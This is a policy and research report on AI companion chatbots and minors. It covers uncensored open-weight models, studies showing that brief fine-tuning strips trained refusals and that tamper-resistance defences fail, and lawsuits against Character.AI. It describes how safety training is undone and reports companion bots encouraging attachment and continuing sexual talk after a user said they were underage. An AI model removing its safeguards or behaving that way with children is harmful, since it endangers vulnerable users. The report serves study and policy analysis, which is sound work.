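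That objection has some force, and Australia's rules partly reflect it. The regulator dropped several duties for model hosts after feedback that they were "disproportionate and infeasible", according to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024). eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), a separate code on pornography and self-harm material, mentions AI companions. A companion service that can produce such material may have to assess the risk to children, but a model host doesn't. Under the code, the host's service also doesn't include material that users generate with a model and store elsewhere. A sexual conversation that stays on a teenager's phone would therefore fall outside the host's responsibility, even if the model came from its site.

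### How many of these models serve as companions

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found 1,643. The largest group was general-purpose chatbots, with about 600 (37%). Another 92 (5.6%) were for sexual role-play (76) or sexual storytelling (16). Lin and colleagues searched GitHub separately, had people check each result, and found 14 such applications among 229 (6.1%). The similar shares give some reason to trust 10a Labs' sorting, at least for this category.

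The sexual role-play and storytelling projects seem to be mostly small and personal. They averaged 3.7 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and the most-starred project had 81. Stars are a weak measure of use, since someone can download a project without starring it.

Lin and colleagues found that the descriptions or tags of 3,446 uncensored models, about 30% of their total, advertised sexual role-play, compared with about 6% of applications. They sorted the models by keyword, which was correct 93% of the time in a sample of 100. Repackaged copies inflate the number of models, but the gap is still large.

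The most likely reason is that a role-play model works in any general chat program, so a companion doesn't need its own application. The roughly 600 general-purpose chatbots matter for the same reason, although 10a Labs' data doesn't show how many people use them as companions. Another possible reason is that publishers upload far more role-play models than people want.

Conversations from a hosted companion service with its own safety rules can also help train these models, which have none. Lin and colleagues found 28 datasets of harmful text collected from websites, including role-play forums and Character.AI.

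Many people who want sexual role-play with an uncensored model can use a website instead of installing one. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran such models, and 37 offered sexual role-play. The share is probably lower among uncensored chatbot sites in general, because the researchers drew partly on directories of sexual chatbots. These sites run on servers that someone operates, so a state attorney general may have someone to sue. The number of uncensored models available for download is a poor guide to how many teenagers run one, because a 15-year-old would probably find a website easier to use than a local model.

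None of the studies measured use on phones. 10a Labs searched for application code on GitHub, not for apps in app stores, and its results wouldn't necessarily include a runner app that lets users choose any model. It found 110 applications that mention the messaging app Telegram. Someone can use a Telegram chatbot from a phone, but the model normally runs on another computer.

The studies didn't measure harm to users. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious based on their apparent purpose, such as hacking or fraud, not on whether they had harmed anyone. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, so its public counts can't distinguish a researcher who downloads a model 20 times from 20 teenagers who each download it once. To find out how many 15-year-olds use uncensored models as companions, researchers would have to survey teenagers and ask specifically about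 software that runs on their own devices.

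## Experiments on safeguards trained into the weights

If a model's trained refusals could survive later changes to the weights, a developer could protect a 15-year-old on an offline phone without relying on an account, a store or a license. Researchers haven't yet found a method that reliably does this. They have come closest with dangerous scientific knowledge, which is easier to keep out of a model than affectionate behavior.

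### How easily safety training wears off

Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests late in training. They first train it to predict text from an enormous collection (pretraining), then adjust its behavior using examples of good answers and ratings (post-training).

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little further training can weaken these safeguards. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one round on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. The share of 330 test requests that received the most harmful grade of answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers can retrain through OpenAI's service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing 500 examples of safe behavior into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

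The loss of safety from fine-tuning varies a lot between models. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca caused no obvious loss in Llama 3 but a severe one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A hobbyist who trains Qwen on love stories to improve its writing might therefore also change how it answers a user who mentions self-harm. Neither result comes from training on romantic text, so the size of that risk is unknown.

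### Training a model to resist retraining

Since Qi and colleagues' paper, researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals last. Some try to make harmful retraining ineffective. Others let it work but make it ruin the model's general abilities. Researchers test a defense by altering the released model as an attacker would, then measuring how often it complies with harmful requests and how capable it still is.

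*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmful compliance under its worst attack. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. One of these, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model.

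Defenses appear to work better against weak attackers. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short training run with little harmful data and tuned the defenses to match. Under those conditions, a method called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was largely ineffective against the full attack.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then let the attacker continue the harmful training at three different speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In all 72, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same kind of scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defended models finished within 0.013 of an undefended one. Still, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

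Their explanation is that every defense assumes a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly. The developer must set these limits before release, and the attacker can then exceed them.

A newer method, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), has the developer simulate a long attack. During training, the developer retrains a copy of the model on harmful data and records how far the weights moved, a displacement δ. The developer then adjusts the original weights θ to keep this quantity low:

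α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

The loss is low when the model gives safe answers, so the formula favors weights that are safe both as released and after the simulated attack. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the loss after the attack counts. Reusing one δ for many adjustments reduces computation enough to make long simulations practical.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a recent phone. In one test, 18.2% of harmful requests succeeded after an attack, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. However, the paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from attacks using just one of three datasets. In the same test with another dataset, 71.4% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 76.1% for the model with ordinary safety training. A simulated attack also has a fixed length, so Zloczower and colleagues' objection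 still applies to it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open models as limited. According to the same review, as cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defenses last several hundred.

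### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the unwanted material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on topics related to biological weapons. Their strong filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

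The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the missing material. The safeguard withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. But the filtered models could use the relevant facts when a prompt contained them.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, while one trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The ratio between the two amounts grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at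 1 billion.

Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, or roughly fifteen novels. Anyone with the text and a suitable computer could train on that much quickly. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about their own 10,000 training steps. They suggest that the real obstacle for an attacker is finding good data about weapons, but love stories are easy to find.

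*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the filtering results. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers and contain the same information, but they can learn new material at different speeds. A guarantee based only on what the model doesn't know would therefore have to hold for the fastest learner among them. The paper constructs a model that holds no information about a task and still learns it in one training step.

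They also retested two of O'Brien and colleagues' models in a much shorter attack of 293 updates. The filtered model as released reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. An equivalent version of the filtered model, which gave identical answers at release, reached 69.3%. On questions held back from training, this version still scored lower than the unfiltered model (54.0% versus 60.0%), but three runs of each are too few to tell whether the gap is real. Filtering probably slows an attacker down, but the original result overstates how much of the delay comes from missing knowledge.

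### Why companionship is harder to remove than knowledge

Filtering the training data of a model such as Google's Gemma so that it couldn't play a girlfriend would also remove text the model needs for ordinary tasks. Affection appears in novels, song lyrics, condolence letters and messages between friends, and a model that hadn't learned from such text would be bad at writing a wedding toast. By contrast, facts about making a virus more infectious appear in a small share of documents, and a general assistant never needs them. Role-play is the skill of writing dialogue for a character, and flattery is hard to separate from encouragement. A companion uses these ordinary abilities together in conversations with a particular user over weeks.

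Experiments on other behaviors had similar results. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects that filtered toxic text out of pretraining data. Both produced models that were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of the projects, they found no consistent gain in resistance. They suspect that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. They didn't test this hypothesis on romance, but romance seems a clear example of a tendency.

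*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for AI behavior in general. Adding made-up texts that portray AI favorably to the training data improved behavior, though the benefit shrank after post-training. Also filtering out discussion of AI added little. A developer could try adding stories about AI companions that encourage a child to confide in a parent, but someone could presumably train that habit away later, as with refusals.

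Filtering also depends on identifying the text to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes accurate labeling at scale as the critical difficulty, even for technical subjects. O'Brien and colleagues made a lot of progress with a list of biology terms, but no list of words separates the romance a chatbot shouldn't offer a child from *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13. Some researchers try to gather the unwanted knowledge into one part of the weights during training so that they can delete that part afterwards. This method tolerates many missed labels, but deleting the part that handles affection would still make the model worse at harmless tasks such as writing a wedding toast.

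The developer could leave the ability in and train the model not to use it with children. That would again depend on post-training, which people can undo. The safeguard would also have to withstand the most skilled person who wants to remove it, because one person who succeeds can share the modified model with everyone.

### Why the weights can't apply an age limit

A language model computes the probability of each possible reply from two things, the text it receives and its weights:

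P(reply | text, weights)

The model computes the probabilities for its next word from its weights and the text it receives, which includes the character description, any saved notes and the conversation. The user's age isn't a separate input, so if a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old type the same words into the same app, the model gives both the same probabilities. Training can't change this, because it changes only the weights, and both users have the same weights.

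A model can adapt its reply to a user's age only if something in the text indicates it. A developer can train the model to stop the romance when a user mentions being in ninth grade. This should help with children who are open about their age, but a child who wants the romance to continue can delete the remark and not repeat it. The model might also guess from slang or homework questions, but then it would sometimes treat a teacher as a child and a well-read 15-year-old as an adult.

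The app could add the phone's age bracket to the text the model reads, and the developer could train the model to respect it. This is probably the most useful way training can help. The protection would still depend on the app adding the line and preventing the user from editing it. Training the model to treat everyone as a child until the text says otherwise wouldn't help, because a teenager could open the model in a runner app and type that the user is 34. An app could check the phone's age signal before unlocking an adult mode, but then the app rather than the model would be enforcing the age limit.

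The weights can hold a rule that is the same for everybody, such as never writing sexual dialogue, but it would bind adults too.

Even an app that knows the user's exact age needs rules about what to allow. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts agreed that sexually explicit exchanges are wrong for all minors. They considered crushes and flirting acceptable at 12 or 13, as safe practice. They disagreed about kissing and suggestive themes, which some would allow from about 14 and others only at 18. Several thought maturity should count for more than age. California's SB 1119 is simpler and treats any romantic interest in a child as something to prevent.

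### How unmodified models behave as companions

A developer's choices still affect anyone who loads the unmodified model. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used Reddit posts about attachment to chatbots to write 368 messages of the kind that attached users send. They sent these to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and to two hosted ones, o3-mini and Claude 4. For all four, replies that encouraged the bond were much more common than replies that set limits.

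The models still differed. In one message, the user thanked the chatbot for being the only one who truly understood them. Phi-4 replied that it was glad and mentioned professional counselors. Gemma replied that it doesn't experience things as humans do, but also that the message meant "*so* much" to it and that it was grateful for the user too. No character description called for this warmth. It's unclear whether a reply like Gemma's would break a rule against claiming to be conscious, because it contains both a disclaimer and an expression of gratitude.

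Tests that use single messages miss how a relationship builds. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play one of four adult users, such as a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 turns. In some conversations the user gradually treated the chatbot as a person, became attached to it or came to depend on it. In others the user did all three, and in those conversations six of the eight models encouraged the bond significantly more than in ordinary conversations with the same users.

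All eight models were hosted. Models from different companies differed much more than models from the same company, so Singh and colleagues think that post-training matters more than size. If that also holds for open-weight models, a model small enough to run on a phone could set limits as well as a large one. The effect sizes are uncertain because the two AI judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 comparisons, though they ranked the models in the same order.

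There seem to be no comparable tests in which the user claims to be a minor, at least for romance with small open-weight models. Singh and colleagues considered including such a user but decided against it, partly because they would have had to score the same reply differently depending on the user's age. *CAREBench* (2026) covers child safety, but it scores whether a model recognizes disguised requests and whether its answers would help someone exploit a child, so a chatbot can pass even if it tells a 13-year-old that it loves them.

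### What a character description can do alone

A character description can change a model's replies without changing its weights, since even routine instructions have some effect. Qi and colleagues tested the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo with the standard instructions that came with different datasets, and its rate of harmful answers was 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%. They attribute the differences to the instructions, none of which told the model to play a girlfriend.

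CoMPASS provides stronger evidence that text is enough, since the models' weights were the same in the escalating and the ordinary conversations. In the biology experiments, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions on the missing topics once the prompt supplied the facts. A character description similarly supplies a name, a history and a relationship.

*CompanionBench* (2026), which is meant to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, ranks role-play models near the bottom, although they are the most immersive.

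These results don't show how much of a local companion's behavior comes from its character description. The most direct test would compare how often one small model replies romantically to a user who says they are 15, with and without a girlfriend character. Repeating the test with an uncensored copy of the model could show what the change in weights adds. Some of the materials already exist. *Beyond Her* (2026) sorts role-play characters into types that include a supportive friend and a romantic companion, and *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) includes test scenarios for friendships and romantic relationships.

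On the evidence, the character description probably accounts for most of the romance, because ordinary models can already express affection and role-play. Modified weights probably matter more for explicit sexual content, which many developers train their models to refuse. If so, removing uncensored models from a repository would do little to stop a teenager who runs an ordinary Gemma model and describes a girlfriend in the app's scenario field.

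### Replies to a user in crisis

Most safety tests reward refusals, but Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) point out in *DistressBench* that refusing is the wrong response to someone in distress. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and the criteria for a good reply, and the researchers tested 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step toward outside help. The best model scored 74.6% on calming the situation, and the median model scored 46.0%.

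Safeguards trained into open-weight models have particular weaknesses. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) reports that some of these models refuse fairly often when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study of OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of risk increased. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the largest share of inappropriate replies among five models. OLMo-2-32b and Llama 4 Scout are both too large to run on a phone.

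Smaller models also have trouble noticing a crisis, as Menta's results suggested. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) measured how well models label text that clinicians had already labeled. For people with current, active suicidal thoughts, the results included these:

| Model | Share of cases caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72% | 81% |
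| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 86% |

The percentages in the middle column are consistent with a set of 54 cases, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models is large enough to matter to a developer choosing which one an app should download.

Hossain et al. and Zloczower et al. measured whether models still refuse harmful requests after retraining, but not whether they still refer suicidal users to a helpline. A fine-tune that makes a model more romantic might or might not remove those referrals, and its publisher would have to test for that separately.

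## What happened when rules were enforced on hosted companions

Lawsuits and regulators have pushed the companies behind Replika and Character.AI to change how their companions treat children. Both companies ran the servers, held the accounts and earned money from users, which gave courts and regulators several ways to apply pressure. When a companion runs on the user's own device, some of these ways are unavailable and others are weaker.

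### Italy and Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country because of risks to children, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). Replika's US developer, Luka, had said that minors couldn't use the app, but up to the day of the order it had no age check at sign-up or afterwards, according to the European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*.

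Luka later introduced an age check. In April 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million, found the new check deficient in several respects, and ordered Luka to comply with EU data protection law. A court challenge to the decision was pending, according to the Garante's press release. After more than two years of enforcement, Luka still had no age check that satisfied the regulator. The suspension was a much blunter measure, but Luka could carry it out immediately because it could stop serving a whole country from its own machines.

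The Garante's authority came from data protection law, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU but exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes. When a 15-year-old in Milan chats with a model in PocketPal AI, the messages stay on the phone and no company processes them, so the Garante would have nothing to suspend. It could suspend data processing by Layla's optional cloud service, but that would affect only users who switch the service on.

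The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model. This approach could work against open-weight developers such as Google or Alibaba, because they process personal data when they train a model, wherever people later run it. But such an inquiry protects the people whose data was used in training, and wouldn't give a regulator much control over how the model talks to a child.

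### Character.AI's exclusion of minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited minors to two hours of such chats a day. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that the decision followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. After the ban, minors could still use other features, including one called Stories.

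The company made this change before any court ordered it to. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but others questioned how Character.AI would determine users' ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The doubts seem justified. In January 2026 Kentucky alleged that children could still get into open-ended chats by entering a false birth date. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service, also says the limits are easy to evade this way, though its evidence that minors still have access is anecdotal.

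Companion chatbots don't always change their behavior when a user says they are underage, either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user whose chatbot flirted during a role-play and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. If the app ran offline, the developer might never learn of such a conversation.

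### The suits over Character.AI

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death is the closest parallel to a case against a company that supplies only a model, because she sued Google as well as Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design and allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. Under that theory, a component maker is liable if the component is defective or if the maker substantially took part in building it into the finished product.

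Garcia could point to close ties between Google and Character.AI, whose founders had worked on Google's chatbot model LaMDA. A developer that posts weights publicly usually takes no part in what strangers build with them. Google's connection to a girlfriend character running on Gemma in PocketPal AI would be much weaker than its alleged connection to Character.AI. The theory better fits a modifier who trains a romantic model, writes its character description and tells users which app to load it in. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided how far the theory extends.

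States also brought cases. Kentucky sued on January 8, 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names the company and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It alleges that Shazeer personally coded and designed a substantial part of the model and that both men directed the conduct at issue. It cites the website and the apps in Apple's and Google's stores as part of its evidence that the company does business in Kentucky.

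Naming the founders as defendants matters for small developers because forming a company might not protect someone who wrote the software and decided how to release it. Kentucky's attorney general could try the same approach against a hobbyist who publishes a companion under their own name, but the state would still have to identify that person and bring them into court.

Pennsylvania announced a suit against Character.AI on May 5, 2026, over one chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. The state wants its Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop this immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Character.AI could comply by deleting the character. When a companion runs on the user's phone, the equivalent is a line in a character description, such as "You are a licensed psychiatrist",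 that the user wrote or copied. If the user got the text from a marketplace inside a runner app, the app's developer could remove it from the marketplace, but not from phones that already have it.

All the defendants in these cases supplied or helped build a hosted service, so the cases don't show whether a state could win against someone who only publishes model weights or against the developer of an app that runs models on the user's device.

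### What the bankruptcy put at stake

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In its court filings, the company blamed its legal costs in part but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

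Character.ai warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the brand, the apps and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the intellectual property for $20 million. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

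Character.AI's court-supervised sale gave the states another chance to intervene. The auction originally included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of user data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. The company doesn't attribute that exclusion to the objections, though the timing suggests they helped.

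This episode also shows an advantage of local companions. The same stored conversations that let a host detect a crisis, or an investigator prove a case, became an asset that a failing company could offer for sale. If Layla's maker went bankrupt, a court could sell its name and app, but not the chats of users who had stayed offline, because the company would never have had them. The court also couldn't shut down the copies already on customers' phones.

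Payment companies can also pressure sites to restrict content. Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, restricted some sexual content and banned models of real people under this pressure because it needed revenue. Its card processor still stopped handling its payments over sexual content in May 2025. As the counts of modified models showed, volunteers re-uploaded many of the deleted files to Hugging Face, where downloads are free.

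| Means of pressure | Use against a hosted service | Against a local companion |
|---|---|---|
| Order to a company | Luka had to suspend Replika in Italy | Works against Layla's maker; an anonymous modifier is hard to find |
| Data protection law | The Garante fined Luka | Mostly lapses when no company processes the chats |
| Excluding accounts | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors | The app may have no accounts |
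| Court control of assets | The court must approve the sale of Character.AI's models | Can't recall published weights |
| App store listing | Kentucky used it to show local business | Exists for Layla and PocketPal AI, not for software from outside the store |
| Payment channel | Civitai lost its card processor | Exists for paid apps such as Layla, not for free models |

### Criminal law aimed at the model itself

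A law that makes it a crime to possess or supply a model doesn't depend on finding an operator. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, takes this approach to AI tools for making child abuse images. As introduced, the bill would make it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), punishable by up to five years in prison.

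The definition covers anything, including a program or "information in electronic form", that someone has made or adapted to create such images or to help create them. A weight file has no interface but is plainly information in electronic form, so this wording avoids the problem with California's definition of a chatbot. People at each stage of the supply chain could commit the offense. A modifier who trains an image model on abuse material adapts the model, a repackager who knowingly compresses and uploads the result supplies it, and the person who downloads it possesses it.

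The definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so a general-purpose image model isn't covered merely because it could produce abuse images. This protects ordinary developers, but it makes prosecution difficult when a publisher describes its model as suitable for any kind of picture. The offense also concerns images, so it wouldn't cover a companion that only writes text.

A similar law for companions would face a more basic difficulty, because adults may lawfully have a romantic chatbot and the same file becomes a problem only when a child uses it. By contrast, nobody may lawfully make abuse images, so nobody has a legitimate reason to own a tool built to make them. A ban on possessing companion models would either apply to adults too or criminalize the children it is meant to protect. A ban on supplying them to children, like the rules on selling alcohol, would fit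 better. But people who post a file publicly usually don't know who downloads it, and checking would require an age gate, which repositories don't have.

Police also need a way to discover what is on a device. In 2024, the US government charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, alleging that he used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene images of children on his own computer. Investigators found him because Instagram reported his account after he allegedly sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy. Nothing in the model would have alerted anyone if he had kept the images on his computer, and conversations with an on-device companion rarely leave the phone.

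In February 2025 a federal judge in the same case dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images on constitutional grounds, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of sending them to a minor, went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. The Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to photographs of real child abuse. If a state made it a crime to keep a lawful adult romance model on a home computer, a person charged under that law would have a much stronger *Stanley* defense than the one that succeeded here.

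### What surveys ask about companions

Estimates of how many teenagers use companions depend heavily on how surveys word their questions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It described AI companions as digital friends or characters that they could text or talk with whenever they wanted. Of these teenagers, 72% had used one at least once, and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including practicing conversation, and about 8% for romantic or flirtatious exchanges.

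The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 US teenagers in September and October 2025 about six chatbots by name. It found that 64% used any chatbot and 9% used Character.AI. These results are compatible with the Common Sense survey if many of its respondents had ChatGPT in mind or had tried a companion only once. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a later Common Sense figure that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI. That figure covers AI use in general, so it indicates little about companionship.

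Researchers at Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults for a February 2025 report and found that 19% had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. A single conversation out of curiosity was enough to count, so the figure isn't the share of people in an AI relationship.

None of these questions distinguishes a companion that runs on the phone from one that runs on a server. All six chatbots that Pew named are hosted services. A teenager with a girlfriend character in PocketPal AI could truthfully answer yes to Common Sense's question and no to all six of Pew's, and the data would not distinguish that teenager from one who uses some other website.

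A survey could ask people whether they have used a chatbot that still answers in airplane mode, and then what they use it for. Asking whether they have downloaded an AI chatbot wouldn't work, because people download the ChatGPT app too. Probably only a small percentage use local companions. If the true share were 1%, a simple random sample of 1,000 people would contain about 10 users, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. That is enough to show that local companions are rare but not to describe who uses them.

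### Whether restrictions move users elsewhere

Pew's survey ended about seven weeks before Character.AI's change took full effect, so repeating the same question would give some idea of how many teenagers left. Web traffic is harder to interpret. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, reports Similarweb estimates of about 184 million monthly visits to Character.AI's website when the restriction began. Those visits aren't broken down by age, and one person can make dozens. Kentucky's complaint gives a similar number as a count of people, but it also cites 20 million monthly active users, a more plausible count of individuals.

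The age limit was only one of many changes to the service. According to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, the company replaced models that users liked, added many advertisements, and introduced new filters and age verification. An adult who left because the new model seemed generic would look the same in the traffic data as a 15-year-old who had lost access.

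When a companion service changes or shuts down, at least some users try to recreate their companion elsewhere. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 changes on 19 platforms that altered or ended people's relationships with a chatbot, including Character.AI's exclusion of minors. It compares Reddit posts from before and after the changes and finds immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings. The increases were generally larger when a change cut off more of the relationship. The paper also describes an earlier study that collected open-ended responses from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it shut down. Many of them tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

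These data come from Reddit communities, where people who were upset have more reason to post than people who weren't. They can't be used to identify minors or track users who move to another service. Still, they make it harder to assume that a child who loses a companion simply returns to their previous life.

Moving a companion to another app is often easy because much of it is text. A user can paste the character description and a summary of past chats into SillyTavern or PocketPal AI. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which studied Reddit posts about Character.AI, has a category for posts about joining the service or leaving for alternatives, including community-built migration tools.

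There is little direct evidence of anyone moving to a local model. The clearest comes from *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which included interviews with 13 people in relationships with AI companions. After OpenAI replaced the model they preferred and added stricter safeguards, several moved their companions to other services, and one turned to local models. The interviewees who described their lives were adults, and several had technical experience. We can't tell from one case how often people switch to local models, and teenagers may behave differently.

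### What the UK's age checks suggest

The best-documented comparison is the UK's requirement, which took effect on July 25, 2025, that pornography sites check that visitors are adults. According to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, daily use of VPN apps (which can make a user appear to be in another country) rose from about 650,000 people before the requirement to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Similarweb estimated that UK visits to Pornhub, which had introduced checks, fell by 47% in the first two weeks.

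Some of that drop must be VPN users who now appear to be somewhere else. Others went to sites that ignored the law. The *Washington Post* looked at 90 popular sites in August 2025 and found 14 without age checks, all of which had gained UK visitors. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) estimated that similar laws in US states reduced searches for the largest site that complied by 51%, and increased searches for a large site that didn't comply by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting the gains from the loss wouldn't show how many people gave up.

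These figures don't separate children from adults, and many of the people avoiding the checks were probably adults who didn't want to upload an ID or a photo of their face. The figures do show that restrictions shift a substantial amount of use, mostly to the easiest alternatives.

People who lose access to a hosted companion usually have easier alternatives than a local one. A VPN gets them back to the same site after one installation. A local model requires a recent phone or a laptop, gigabytes of storage, and knowing that such models exist, and it writes less well than a large hosted model. A teenager shut out of Character.AI can first try a false birth date, then another hosted companion, then a website that runs uncensored models. The UK figures therefore probably overstate how many people would turn to local models.

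The gap could narrow as phones get better at running models, and PocketPal AI already reduces the process to a few taps. Stricter rules could also narrow it by closing off the easier options. If hosted services began demanding a verified age, as the GUARD Act would require, a local model would become one of the few companions a 15-year-old could get without lying or asking for help.

### Whether a partial barrier protects children

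Supporters of age limits can accept that some children will get around them, because most who meet an obstacle will presumably give up or use something milder, particularly younger children and those who were only curious. Critics worry that those who persist are the most attached or distressed, and that they will end up with a tool that has no crisis referral, no time limit and nobody reading the messages.

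Both can be true, and some arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a share s of excluded children stay on the service by giving a false age, at the same risk as before. A share m moves to a less protected tool with r times the risk, and the rest stop. Total harm, compared with before the restriction, becomes:

s + m × r

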